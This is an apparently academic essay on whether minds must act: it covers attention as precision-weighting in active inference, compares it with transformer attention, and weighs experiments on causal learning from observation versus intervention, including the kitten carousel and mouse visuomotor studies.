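In 2021, Sandved-Smith and colleagues built the most explicit model of attention as action. Whyte and colleagues describe it as a hierarchy with three levels. The lowest infers which tone is playing from what the agent hears. The second infers whether the agent is focused or distracted, and this state sets the precision of the link between sounds and tones at the lowest level. The third represents whether the agent's awareness of its own attention is high or low, and this sets how precisely the second level registers whether the agent is focused.

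Some invented figures illustrate the effect of a change in precision when the possibilities are discrete. Suppose one tone in five is an "oddball" that differs from the rest. A focused agent registers either kind of tone correctly 95% of the time, and a distracted agent 60% of the time. After registering an oddball, the focused agent should be 83% confident that one occurred, but the distracted agent should be only 27% confident and will probably carry on as if nothing had happened. The same reasoning applies one level up, where low awareness makes the agent slow to conclude that it is distracted.

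The agent prefers to be focused, because that is its task, but it sometimes becomes distracted. It can then select a policy that returns it to focus. This selection is the mental action, and the agent has no reason to make it until it infers that its mind has wandered. In the simulations, the agent stayed distracted for longer when its awareness was low, and noticed the distraction only when an oddball, an unexpected tone, produced prediction errors large enough to change its beliefs at every level.

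Whyte and colleagues say this model is meant to clarify concepts and makes no empirical predictions yet. It does establish that the idea of covert action is coherent, because the agent compares alternatives by their expected results and changes its own processing without affecting the tones.

A similar cycle can arise without any such choice, however. *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* (2025) describes a network with one parameter that balances its expectations against its input. When the network's recent errors have become small, the parameter tends to switch to a high value, and the expectations dominate. When the errors have become large, it tends to switch back, and the input dominates. The network therefore alternates between focus and mind-wandering, but it switches by a threshold instead of the policy used in the three-level model. So an observer can't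 conclude that a system is performing mental actions just because its attention alternates in this way.

### The theory that to see is to look

Whyte and colleagues build a theory of consciousness on models like these. They link the contents of consciousness to the system's beliefs about hidden states, q(s) in the free-energy formula, so a person's experience cannot change unless those beliefs do. But many of the brain's beliefs are unconscious. On their account, a belief is conscious if it can inform a choice between policies, including policies for reporting what one sees. It doesn't have to inform an actual choice, but it must outlast rapid changes in sensation and be precise enough to distinguish one state of the world from another. They consider this condition necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains, and take no position on very different systems.

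*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that conscious content changes only if there is active inference. Both papers use the slogan "to see is to look". Looking includes covertly attending to a place or a colour, and Robinson and colleagues count "essentially any policy-guided gain control" in a system such as the brain as active inference. They exclude processes that no policy guides, which may include interpretation and imagery. They acknowledge that, with a definition this broad, it may be impossible to stop all active inference without making a person unconscious. They therefore plan to test the weaker consequence that experience changes more slowly when there is less active inference. A later section describes the experiment.

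The bolder thesis doesn't follow from the link between experience and belief. In the sound example, the estimate moves from 0 to 8 when the signal arrives while the signal's precision stays at 4, so the belief changes without any control of gain. Whyte and colleagues point out that if the senses had no precision, beliefs would continue on their existing course, as when someone counts silently in her head. In the formula, too, a signal with zero precision leaves the estimate at 0. The signal must therefore have some weight to change the belief, but a policy need not have set that weight, since an engineer could have fixed it at 4 in the factory.

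Robinson and colleagues therefore need the further premise that, in brains, a policy always helps to set the precision of signals that change experience. That may be true, and experiments can bear on it, but it concerns brains, not every possible mind. The thesis also covers only changes in content, so a being that experienced a single unvarying hum could satisfy it without ever acting. Even if the thesis is true, then, it falls short of the constitutive claim.

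### Which kinds of gain control count

If all control of gain counted as action, the claim that minds must act would exclude almost nothing. A phone that uses a Kalman filter to track its position recalculates its gain with each reading. The fixed-camera system could learn that its frames are noisier at night and give them less weight then. Any good predictor with noisy input has to do something similar. "A mind must act" would therefore mean little more than "a mind must predict well", and defenders of prediction without action could agree with that.

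Limanowski and Friston's requirement of a descending prediction doesn't solve the problem. A higher level of the camera system might infer that night has fallen and send the lower levels a prediction of noise. That is a top-down prediction of precision, but the system has not evaluated any alternative. Robinson and colleagues' phrase "policy-guided" suggests a stricter test, which the three-level model passes and the camera system fails. To pass, a system must represent more than one way of setting its gain and select one based on the predicted results.

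Sudden noises are a hard case for the stricter test. Ransom and Fazelpour (2020) explain in *The Many Faces of Attention* how the predictive account handles them. A person is reading, so her brain gives little weight to errors from elsewhere. Then a door slams, causing a large, abrupt error. She has learned that statistical noise usually varies slowly and slightly, so her brain treats the abruptness as a sign of precision and gives the error more weight. She hears the slam, so her experience has changed, but on this account neither she nor any part of her brain chose between listening and not listening. In the 2015 exchange, Fazelpour suggested that this adjustment happens sideways, within a single level of the hierarchy, which would put it among the local processes that Limanowski and Friston exclude.

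A defender of the thesis could reply that she had already selected a policy of reading while remaining open to interruption. That is plausible for a parent with a baby asleep upstairs, but less so for someone absorbed in a novel. And if every waking person always has such a policy, it can't explain why experience changes when it does. Another reply is that the slam triggers a very fast selection before she becomes aware of the slam. This is an empirical hypothesis, but it needs evidence of the selection beyond the fact that she heard the slam. The remaining option is to fall back on Whyte and colleagues' condition, under which the belief that a door slammed is conscious because it *could* inform what she does next. This handles the example well, but it makes the capacity to choose essential to consciousness and drops the requirement that a choice come before each change.

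Hohwy said in 2015 that how to treat automatic attention was still an open question. The philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings had asked him how the theory separates attention from other things that make a signal strong. He replied that strong signals receive a further boost, and that attention may turn out to be a broader notion than most people think. Broadening the notion protects the theory from counterexamples but makes the theory less informative. Robinson and colleagues face the same choice when they discuss reports of consciousness without attention. Because they define attention so broadly, they think it plausible that active inference is still present in these cases. They accept that someone would still have to make the full argument.

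Whyte and colleagues respond to the worry that their theory is too flexible by naming results that would count against it. Nearly all active-inference models of attention treat it as a change in sensory precision, so an attentional effect that no such model could reproduce would count seriously against the theory. They also predict that if a rewarding image competes with a more informative one, the pull of the reward should offset the pull of the information when people select what to attend to. A robust failure to find this trade-off would make the theory less plausible. Both results would be real problems for the theory, but they concern how people select what to attend to and wouldn't show whether experience can change when nobody selects anything.

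### Two films on one screen

Even voluntary attention, which seems the easiest case for the middle view, is difficult to explain in terms of precision. In *Attention in the predictive mind*, Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017) base their objection on an experiment by Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen, published in 1975. Participants saw films of a hand-clapping game and a ball game, superimposed by half-silvered mirrors. They could easily follow either film and ignore the other, and could switch whenever they liked.

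The size of prediction errors can't explain this. Someone following the clapping expects more clapping, so the ball game produces most of the errors. If attention went to the largest errors, she would switch to the ball game at once. Expected precision doesn't explain it either, because the two films are equally clear and she has no reason to think otherwise.

Hohwy answers that the expectation can make itself true, because raising the gain on a signal lifts it above the brain's background noise and so makes it more precise. Ransom and colleagues accept this, but point out that it applies equally to both films. Suppose each film has a precision of 1, and attending to either would raise its precision to 4. The expectation "this film would become clearer if I attended to it" is then true of both, so it can't explain why she attends to the clapping.

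Andy Clark, another philosopher who defends predictive processing, disagrees. In *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention* (2017), he argues that the objection starts from desire without explaining it, when voluntary attention begins with changing beliefs. He holds that a desire is a kind of belief that action can make true. Whatever would normally explain why a person suddenly wants to watch the ball game can therefore also explain why she acquires the corresponding belief.

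Ransom and Fazelpour reply that almost any explanation can be redescribed in this way, and that the redescription matters only if it yields new predictions. They add that covert attention lacks the kind of error that drives bodily action. If someone wants tea and hasn't got any, her sensory input doesn't match the prediction that she has some. But if she keeps her eyes on a page and wants to attend to a lamp at the edge of her vision, she can already see the lamp and doesn't need to move. The only false prediction seems to be "I am attending to the lamp", and they find it hard to see what it would mean to expect errors in that prediction to be precise. Block and Siegel, in *Attention and perceptual adaptation*, similarly argue that the predictive account of many attentional phenomena is either mistaken or offers no distinctive explanation.

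The three-level model suggests a better answer than Clark's. Its agent attends to the tones because it prefers being focused, and that preference comes from the task. Similarly, an instruction to follow the clapping would give a participant a preference that breaks the tie between the films. If she has no preference, a model that assigns the two policies equal probability can still pick one at random, which seems a reasonable account of attending on a whim. Ransom and colleagues would object that a policy of attending to whatever one wants presupposes the want it was supposed to explain. This objection is a problem for the claim that minimising prediction error is all the brain ever does, but not much of one for the claim only that attention is a form of action, because actions normally depend on wants.

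The objection supports the middle view. If neither the signals nor a person's expectations about their reliability determine which film she follows, then something else about her does, which is a good reason to say that she selects it.

*Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (2020) argues that emotionally important things can capture attention even when people expect the signal to be imprecise. Ransom and Fazelpour give the example of a hiker who hears a rustle in the bushes. It is probably the wind, but it might be a cougar, so she should attend to it anyway. A model that scores policies by their outcomes can take into account how bad a cougar attack would be. But a frightened hiker, like the reader who hears the door slam, doesn't seem to select anything.

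A person who cannot use her muscles could still attend to her own thoughts, and the theory explains this kind of attention least well. Hohwy suggested that the brain might lower the gain on errors at sensory levels and so raise it at the more abstract levels where thought takes place. Ransom and Fazelpour ask what regularity someone could use to learn that her thoughts are about to become precise, and what corrects them in place of the outside world. Hohwy called thought the "next big frontier" for the theory. The question matters for the patients discussed in a later section, who can perform only covert actions.

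### Attention in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, also have a mechanism called attention. At each position in a text, the network scores the current token and every earlier one by comparing a list of numbers derived from the current token, called the query, with a list derived from each token being scored, called its key. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Finally, it uses these weights to average a third set of lists, called the values.

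This can be the same calculation as in the sound example. Suppose two tokens have values of 0 and 10, and scores of 0 and 1.386. Their weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the weighted average is 8. In general, if each score is the natural logarithm of a precision, the result is exactly a precision-weighted mean. The weights also depend on context, so the same word can matter much more in one sentence than in another. On the broadest definition of gain control, a transformer does this thousands of times for every token it processes.

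The scores arguably measure relevance rather than reliability. When a transformer processes a pronoun, it may give a large weight to the name the pronoun refers to, although that name is no less noisy than the other words. But Ransom and colleagues' example of the two films suggests that human attention also follows relevance when reliability is equal, so any objection to transformers on this ground would also apply to humans.

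Limanowski and Friston's criterion gives a clearer reason for doubt. While a transformer processes a text, information passes from earlier layers to later ones, and no later layer sends predictions of precision back down. (Generated tokens do return as input, which a later section discusses.) But the layers of a transformer needn't correspond to the levels of a brain's hierarchy. An early layer might detect that a passage is sarcastic, and a later layer might weight its words accordingly. Context would then set the gain without any descending connections, and it isn't obvious why the direction of the connections should decide whether something is an action.

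The stricter test, which requires a selected policy, is more informative. The attention mechanism computes one set of weights from the tokens it has. It doesn't represent several possible sets and compare their expected results, the way the agent in the three-level model does when it returns to its task. The objection is to this lack of alternatives, not to the computation being automatic, since whatever neurons do when a person selects a policy may be just as automatic. A large network might have learned to represent and compare alternatives elsewhere in its layers, but researchers would have to examine that network to find out, because attention weights alone are no evidence that it has.

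By this test, transformer attention resembles the reader's response to the slamming door more than a participant's choice of film. Anyone who defends the thesis about conscious content by counting automatic capture of attention as action therefore has little reason to deny that a language model acts throughout pretraining, even though it has no influence on the text it is trained on.

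## Can a passive observer settle what an experiment would settle?

Shifting attention changes how much weight a signal gets, while moving the eyes brings in a different signal. Since 2012 Friston and his colleagues have compared eye movements to experiments. A person sees only a tiny part of a scene sharply at any moment, so someone unsure whether a shape in the hall is a visitor or a coat has to look at the part that would distinguish them. *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* treats each saccade, a rapid eye movement between points, as an experiment that tests beliefs about what causes the data it gathers. In a simulation in *What is value*, the agent's uncertainty about what it was looking at rose briefly during each saccade and usually ended lower than before.

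If looking is a kind of experimenting, a system that cannot act may never be able to choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations, however long it watches. The mathematics supports much of this evidential claim about action.

### Expected information gain

According to *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, the best experiments are those that will change beliefs the most. Expected information gain makes this precise. Before taking an action a, an agent considers each observation o that might follow, works out how far o would move its beliefs about the hypotheses h, and averages the results according to how probable each observation is:

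expected information gain = Σ p(o|a) KL[p(h|o,a) || p(h)]

The same quantity is also the agent's uncertainty about the observation minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true:

expected information gain = H(o|a) − Σ p(h) H(o|h,a)

The second version shows why unpredictability alone doesn't make an outcome informative. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, but if heads has a probability of 0.5 under every hypothesis, the two terms are equal and the agent learns nothing about the hypotheses from the toss.

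In active inference, agents select policies partly for expected information gain, which is the epistemic part of expected free energy. They also select policies for the outcomes they prefer, so they are not disinterested scientists. *The active construction of the visual world* concedes that the experiments people perform with their eyes are biased by design.

### A tie that watching cannot break

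Suppose a control panel has two lamps, A and B. Each is on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. On one hypothesis, A causes B: A comes on at random, and B copies it through a relay that reverses the signal one time in ten. On the other, B causes A in the same way. Both hypotheses imply that both lamps are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, only A is on 5% of the time, and only B is on 5% of the time. The expected information gain from watching is therefore 0 bits, and an observer who starts out considering the hypotheses equally likely will still do so after a million observations.

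Now someone switches A on by hand, overriding whatever normally controls it. If A causes B, B will be on with probability 0.9. If B causes A, switching A on has no effect on B, which will be on with its usual probability of 0.5. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the probability is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The entropies under the separate hypotheses are 0.469 and 1 bits, which average 0.735. The expected gain is the difference, about 0.15 bits.

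If B is on, the odds move from 50:50 to about 64:36 in favour of A causing B. If B is off, which is less likely, they move further, to about 83:17 in favour of B causing A. A single trial is weak evidence, but the evidence builds up quickly over repeated trials. If B matches A in nine trials out of ten, the odds are about 40 to 1 that A causes B. If it matches in only five, they are about 165 to 1 that B causes A.

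The experiment also has to distinguish between the hypotheses. If a hidden third component drives both lamps, switching A on would leave B at 0.5, just as it would if B caused A. To tell these two hypotheses apart, someone would also have to switch B on and look at A.

Eye movements are not experiments in this sense. Looking from one lamp to the other doesn't switch either one on or off, so no sequence of glances could decide between the tied explanations. A saccade selects from what the world is already producing, and a viewer could receive the same images from a camera that somebody else pointed. An intervention makes something happen that might never have happened otherwise. Comparing eye movements to experiments describes well how people search a scene, but it doesn't establish that they need to move their eyes to learn about causes.

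### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that such ties are the normal case. They build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions about causes into three layers. The lowest layer covers what one can expect to see, given what one has seen, the middle layer covers what would happen if one did something, and the highest covers what would have happened if things had gone differently. Their theorem is that, for almost any system of causes, complete knowledge of a lower layer leaves some questions at the higher layers open. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

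For every causal system, there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to some intervention. A passive observer therefore can't tell the two apart, even with more data and computing power.

The gap can also be large. In the lamp example, the missing information is a single bit, but *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which it grows with the square of the system's size, even for a learner with infinite observations. In such a system, a short description may be enough to answer every question about what one would observe, while answering the questions about interventions takes a very long one. The paper offers this as one reason why training a model to predict observations need not make it competent about interventions. But the result concerns worst cases in a family chosen for the purpose, and ordinary streets and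 texts may be much easier to learn from. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes up a more practical problem. It considers models that agree on everything that has happened so far but disagree about some intervention, and examines how far one would have to depart from what was observed to expose the difference.

### What a watcher can add to the data

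The theorem applies to a learner that has only observations. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't rule out causal inference from observations, and much of their work is about how to make such inferences with partial knowledge of what causes what.

One of their examples is an imaginary population in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would if nobody did. The records are misleading because doctors usually give the drug to patients with hypertension, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop hypertension.

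An observer could discover this without running a trial. The records show that 23.75% of patients have hypertension. Among patients who took the drug, all of those with hypertension survived, but only 1.64% of the others did. If the choice of treatment depends on nothing but hypertension and chance, the survival rate with universal treatment is the average of these two figures, weighted by how common hypertension is:

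0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

This is the answer an experiment would have given. But to reach it, the observer must already know how doctors choose, which is a fact about causes that the records alone don't establish.

Assumptions about noise can also help an observer distinguish causal structures that otherwise look the same. Suppose lamp B was sometimes off while A was on, but never on while A was off. Someone who assumes that effects don't occur without their causes can infer that A causes B, because if B caused A, A would sometimes have come on without its cause. *Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002) mentions this as an exception to the rule that observation can't distinguish such structures. The order of events helps too, since B can't cause A if A always changes first, but order alone doesn't show that A causes B. A barometer falls before a storm without causing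 it, because the drop in air pressure affects the barometer sooner.

Sometimes an accident changes one variable much as an experimenter would. Suppose damp gets into A's wiring, and A starts to be on 80% of the time. If A causes B, B will be on 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If B causes A, B will stay at 50%. An observer can then tell which is the cause by watching B, as long as it is right that the damp directly affected only A. The fixed-camera system might similarly find out whether the button at a pedestrian crossing works by comparing how soon the traffic stops when somebody presses it and when nobody does. It could be misled, though, if people press the button mostly at rush hour and the lights run on a different timer then.

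A defender of active inference will ask where the assumptions come from. Statisticians know roughly how doctors make decisions because they have spent their lives dealing with people, and probably nobody would trust a theory about relays that nobody had tested by flipping a switch. That seems right, but it only shows that someone had to intervene at some point. Designers could build the assumptions into a system that had never acted, or the system could learn them from records of what others did.

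### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper. If a log of the control panel has the entry "technician switched A on; B came on", the reader's odds should move to 64:36, just as the technician's should.

To learn from the entry which lamp controls the other, the reader needs to know that the technician switched A on. Mistaking an action for an observation can also make a system infer too much. If a system is sure that B causes A, switches A on itself, and treats this as an observation, it will raise its probability that B is on to 0.9, when it should stay at 0.5. (Whether language models make this mistake with their own outputs is covered in a later section.) A reader who knows how often the lamps usually match could still learn the causal direction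 from a log that doesn't mark interventions. If the technician sets A at random in a fifth of the entries, the lamps will match 90% of the time if A causes B and 82% of the time if B causes A. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a neural network inferred causal relations from data with unlabelled interventions.

Their own experiments tested whether a learner could learn from recordings how to experiment. The main environment had five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them changed in every episode. A programmed expert first intervened on each variable in turn, then worked out which intervention would raise a given variable the most and carried it out. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions. In all the recordings it learned from, D had no influence on E, even indirectly.

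The researchers then let the agent act in systems where the main influence on E ran through D, and it earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in a given episode, the agent learned to experiment on just the relevant five, including in combinations it had never seen anyone test.

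A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent had to pick the object that was the odd one out on the "correct" dimension, but it wasn't told which dimension that was. It could first change objects in three trials and see what earned a reward. Agents learned this more readily if their training also required them to predict explanations in words, for instance that an object was correct because it was uniquely square. The team gave a text version to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In the prompt's four worked examples, only two of the three dimensions were ever correct. The model could then handle episodes in which the third was correct, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

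Explanations could also take the place of an experiment. In another test, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which of the three mattered. They later chose objects by whichever one the explanations had mentioned.

These results are good evidence that a learner can acquire a general strategy for finding causes without acting during training, but not that it can find the causes in a new system by watching alone. The agents ran their own experiments when tested, and follow-up tests confirmed that this was necessary. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal systems were small and contained no feedback loops, and that active training is often more efficient. The expert in the recordings had also acted, so although the experiments count against the view that the learner must intervene during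 training, they leave open whether someone must. Richens and Everitt's theorem derives a causal model from good decisions across many interventions, regardless of who intervenes.

Language models are well placed to learn the results of experiments from passive observation, because people write down so many of their experiments, from clinical trials to attempts to fix a printer. Even so, *The Causal Description Gap* cites benchmarks on which the models' causal reasoning is uneven.

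### Choosing the data and knowing who caused it

An active learner has several advantages that are easy to confuse. It can choose data to answer its questions, it knows which events it caused, and it may pay more attention. Psychologists separate some of these advantages by "yoking" participants: one person decides what to test, and another sees the same tests and results.

Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, tested 180 students with drawings of circular television antennas. Each antenna received one of two channels, depending either on one feature (its size or angle) or on a combination of the two. Active learners designed each antenna and then found out its channel. Their yoked partners saw the same antennas in the same order, and a third group saw antennas the researchers had generated. The active learners classified new antennas more accurately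 than the other two groups, which did about equally well. MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated a 2014 version of the experiment online. Active learners again did better than their yoked partners.

The partners had the same data, so its content can't explain the difference. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, suggest that people collect data to test the hypothesis they currently have in mind. Someone who suspects that size matters will design antennas that differ in size, which gives little help to a partner who is wondering about the angle. The 2010 results fit this explanation. Tests close to the true boundary between the channels were objectively the most informative, and active learners who chose them did better, but their partners got no clear benefit from receiving them.

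An ideal Bayesian learner wouldn't have this problem. It would assign a probability to every hypothesis and update all the probabilities after seeing each antenna, so it would reach the same conclusion no matter who had designed the antennas. The yoking results are therefore evidence about people, who can consider only a few hypotheses at a time. They may also apply to some artificial learners, but they don't show that a passive observer lacks any evidence.

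Choosing what to test can also hinder learning. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues note in *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* that when the rule combined size and angle, many participants in the 2014 study varied only one of the two and did worse than people who saw a random selection. However, the 2010 study and the online replication did find an active advantage for such rules. MacDonald and Frank found that people improved more if they watched first and chose afterwards than in the reverse order. Apparently people need some passive learning to know what is worth testing.

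In causal tasks, it also matters whether the learner knows where an event came from. Lagnado and Sloman had 33 students learn from 50 tests of an imaginary rocket, in which temperature affected pressure and pressure affected whether the rocket launched. When the students only watched, they strongly preferred a wrong model in which temperature and pressure were separate causes of the launch. When they could set the temperature or the pressure themselves, the correct model was the most popular, although their choices overall were not reliably different from guessing. The students who only watched could have ruled out the wrong model from what they saw, because at a given pressure, the temperature made no difference to whether the rocket launched.

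*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports a later series of four experiments, which ruled out that people who intervened did better because their data were more informative. The last experiment supported a simpler explanation based on timing. People who have just done something can take the changes that follow to be its effects. An observer who saw when each intervention happened could use the same cue.

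Sobel and Sommerville (2010) report that adults and four-year-olds learn causal relations better from their own actions than from observing the same events without knowing which actions produced them. This comparison changes two things at once, because the observers neither act nor know about the actions. In the second experiment of *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children who did not choose and carry out the interventions themselves learned just as well as children who did. The quality of the interventions predicted how well children learned only when the children had made the interventions themselves, so the two groups may have learned in different ways.

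Sometimes the most useful data rarely occur unless somebody intervenes. Bramley and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people watched short clips of pucks sliding around a table and tried to infer the hidden forces between them. The viewers detected attraction 82% of the time but repulsion only 53% of the time, because pucks that repel each other seldom stay close for long enough to show it. When Bramley's team let participants drag the pucks with a mouse, the participants identified masses and forces more accurately than people who watched undisturbed pucks. In some conditions but not others, they also outperformed people who watched replays of their sessions. This suggests that a good part of the benefit came from the evidence they produced rather than from the act of producing it.

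### When a replay looks different

Acting seems to affect how people perceive depth in identical images. As a person moves her head, the image of a surface shifts and deforms on her retina. This pattern, called optic flow, carries information about the surface's shape. *Self-motion and the perception of stationary objects* (Wexler, Panerai and colleagues, 2001) reports that people who moved perceived a different three-dimensional structure from people who kept still, even though both received the same visual stimulus. *Perception of plane orientation from self-generated and passively observed optic flow* (van Boxtel, Wexler and Droulez) reports that people judged a surface's orientation more precisely when their own movement had produced the flow than when they saw a replay.

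The reason may be that the replay is ambiguous. For a slanted surface, the relevant property of the flow is roughly ω tan σ, where σ is the slant and ω is how fast the surface rotates relative to the viewer. If a viewer moves her head sideways at 125 millimetres a second while looking at a stationary surface 668 millimetres away, ω is 0.187 radians a second. A slant of 45° then gives a flow of 0.187, but a surface with a slant of 30° would give the same flow if it was also turning, so that ω was 0.324. Someone watching the replay can't tell the two surfaces apart, whereas a viewer who knows how fast she moved, and assumes that surfaces usually stay still, can conclude that the slant is 45°.

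*A unified probabilistic model of the perception of three-dimensional structure* (Colas, Droulez and colleagues, 2006) presents a Bayesian model based on this assumption and the assumption that objects are rigid, and compares it with the results of six sets of experiments. The model reproduced a wide range of findings from both moving and stationary observers. It treats the viewer's movement as a known quantity, so it makes no difference whether she decided to move or someone pushed her in a wheelchair, as long as she has accurate information about the movement. A camera with a motion sensor could use the same information without controlling where it went. Replaying only the images leaves this information out, much as the control panel's log does when the technician's entries are unmarked.

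People seem to need such non-visual information for some judgements. In experiments described in *The accuracy of object motion perception during locomotion*, people who moved through a detailed virtual environment under their own control judged a moving object's path accurately. When the display only simulated their movement, they tended to see the object as approaching.

Other researchers doubt that people use information about their own movement to judge slant. Fantoni, Caudek and Domini (2014), in *Misperception of rigidity from actively generated optic flow*, showed people two surfaces with different slants, using the head speed and viewing distance in the example above. Someone who knew how they were moving and assumed that surfaces stay still should have seen a rigid structure, but the participants saw the surfaces turn relative to each other. They had the same biases when they kept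 still and watched the replay. *Perceived Surface Slant Is Systematically Biased in the Actively-Generated Optic Flow* cites earlier work by the same researchers in which signals from outside the retina made a negligible contribution. The two sets of findings may be compatible, since van Boxtel and colleagues measured the direction in which a surface tilts, and the sceptics studied how steep it looks. Either way, the dispute is about whether people use a signal that a passive observer could also receive.

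### Could missing evidence mean a missing mind?

Machines allow a cleaner test than people do. Researchers could train three copies of a network on the same causal systems. One would choose its own interventions, another would receive the first copy's complete log with every intervention marked, and the third would receive the log without the marks. If the second copy learned as much as the first, having the data and knowing where they came from would be enough. If it learned less, that would be because of how such networks learn, since an ideal learner would get the same evidence from the marked log as from acting. Comparing the second and third copies would show how much depends on knowing which events were interventions.

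Neither result would show that the copies with the logs lacked minds. An observer who is still at 50:50 about the lamps after a million observations has responded correctly to the evidence. Astronomers can't change a star's mass to see what happens, and nobody takes that as evidence that they lack minds.

A defender of the constitutive claim could argue that a permanent tie is worse than ignorance, because if nothing could ever favour "A causes B" over "B causes A" for a certain system, it is unclear what makes them different hypotheses for that system. They are different if the system would respond differently to them given the right evidence, such as damp in the wiring or an entry in a log, even if that evidence never arrives. But a system might store only how often each combination of lamps occurs, with nothing that would lead it to treat a lamp that someone had switched on differently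 from one that came on by itself. Such a system would have neither hypothesis, rather than being undecided between them, because it would lack the idea of one thing making another happen.

A mind without causal ideas would be seriously limited, but acting is not enough to supply them and may not be necessary. A thermostat intervenes on the temperature without any idea of a cause, while the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained learned from recordings how to use the results of interventions. Such a mind could also still think in some ways. Chalmers's arithmetical thinker, for example, could prove that there are infinitely many primes without thinking about causes.

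## Does learning a model of the world require acting in it?

The developmental claim, that a mind cannot come into being without action, is hard to test because every animal influences its sensory input from the start of its life. But experimenters can remove part of that influence and see what fails to develop. Disease removes part of it in some children, and engineers can build networks that have never acted. The results also matter for the version of the argument from meaning in which understanding depends on the structure of one's model, since a passive learner might acquire the same structure as an active one.

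### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lit enclosure with a beam that turned around a central post. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of the beam. The other rode in a small gondola at the opposite end, and a mechanism moved the gondola to match the first kitten's movements. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the first changed what it saw by walking.

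Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens reached out a paw when lowered towards a surface, blinked at an approaching object, and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a drop under one half. The kittens that had walked did all three, while those that had ridden failed the tests at first but behaved normally after about two days of moving freely in the light.

The carried kittens may have learned to see depth and still failed the tests. All the tests measured how a kitten moved in response to what it saw, so a kitten that saw the drop perfectly well but had never learned to adjust its steps to it would have failed.

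In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and his colleagues let kittens walk with only one eye uncovered and carried them with only the other uncovered. The same kitten avoided the drop when using the first eye but not when using the second, so general timidity or a lack of interest in walking can't explain the failure. Either the signals from the second eye did not convey depth, or the kitten's brain had not learned to use them to control its legs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

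Later researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that carried kittens fail because they pay less attention to their surroundings. Some kittens in their study couldn't walk around but could watch toy cars race on a track. These kittens later distinguished the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. But the kittens watching the cars often moved their heads. Head movement makes near and far objects shift by different amounts in the image, so these kittens had an active way to learn about depth.

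Even the kittens in the gondola were not passive in the way the fixed-camera system is, because they could move their legs and eyes. In later work that involved immobilising the eye, Hein and his colleagues examined whether the development of all visually guided movement depends on eye movements. If it does, the kittens in the gondola still had the kind of action that matters most. The gondola also gave them misleading experience, because kicking did not change the scene.

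Held's experiments on adults led to a similar dispute. People who wore prisms that shifted the scene sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked about, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They also failed when they propelled the wheelchair themselves, so controlling where they went was not enough. Several other laboratories then found that people could adapt during passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that active movement helps people adapt but isn't essential. The psychologist Irvin Rock had concluded in 1966 that movement matters only because it makes certain information available.

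### Mice whose running did not move the scene

In 2017, Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller published a modern version of the kitten experiment in which they also recorded brain activity. They raised mice in darkness except during six two-hour sessions (Attinger 2018, *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex*). In each session, two mice with their heads fixed ran on separate spherical treadmills, each surrounded by a screen showing a virtual corridor. One mouse's running moved both corridors. The other mouse was free to run, and ran about as much, but its running had no effect on what it saw.

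The team then let all the mice run through a corridor that responded to their own running, and recorded from neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex. At random moments the corridor froze for one second. If the brain uses the mouse's running speed to predict how fast the scene should go by, a freeze in the middle of a run should produce a large prediction error.

The team models such a neuron as a subtraction. Suppose running excites the neuron in proportion to the mouse's speed, and the moving scene inhibits it in proportion to the scene's speed. If the mouse runs at 10 centimetres a second and the corridor moves past at the same speed, the two inputs cancel. If the corridor freezes, the inhibition disappears and the neuron receives a net input of 10. But if the corridor freezes while the mouse is standing still, as can happen during a replay, the neuron receives no excitation.

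In the coupled mice, 38.3% of the excitatory neurons responded when the corridor froze during a run, compared with 20.2% in the uncoupled mice. As a group, the coupled mice's neurons hardly responded when the mice stood still and watched a replay of the same freeze. The uncoupled mice's neurons responded as strongly to the replay as they did during a run, which suggests that they were mostly reacting to the change in the image rather than to a failed prediction.

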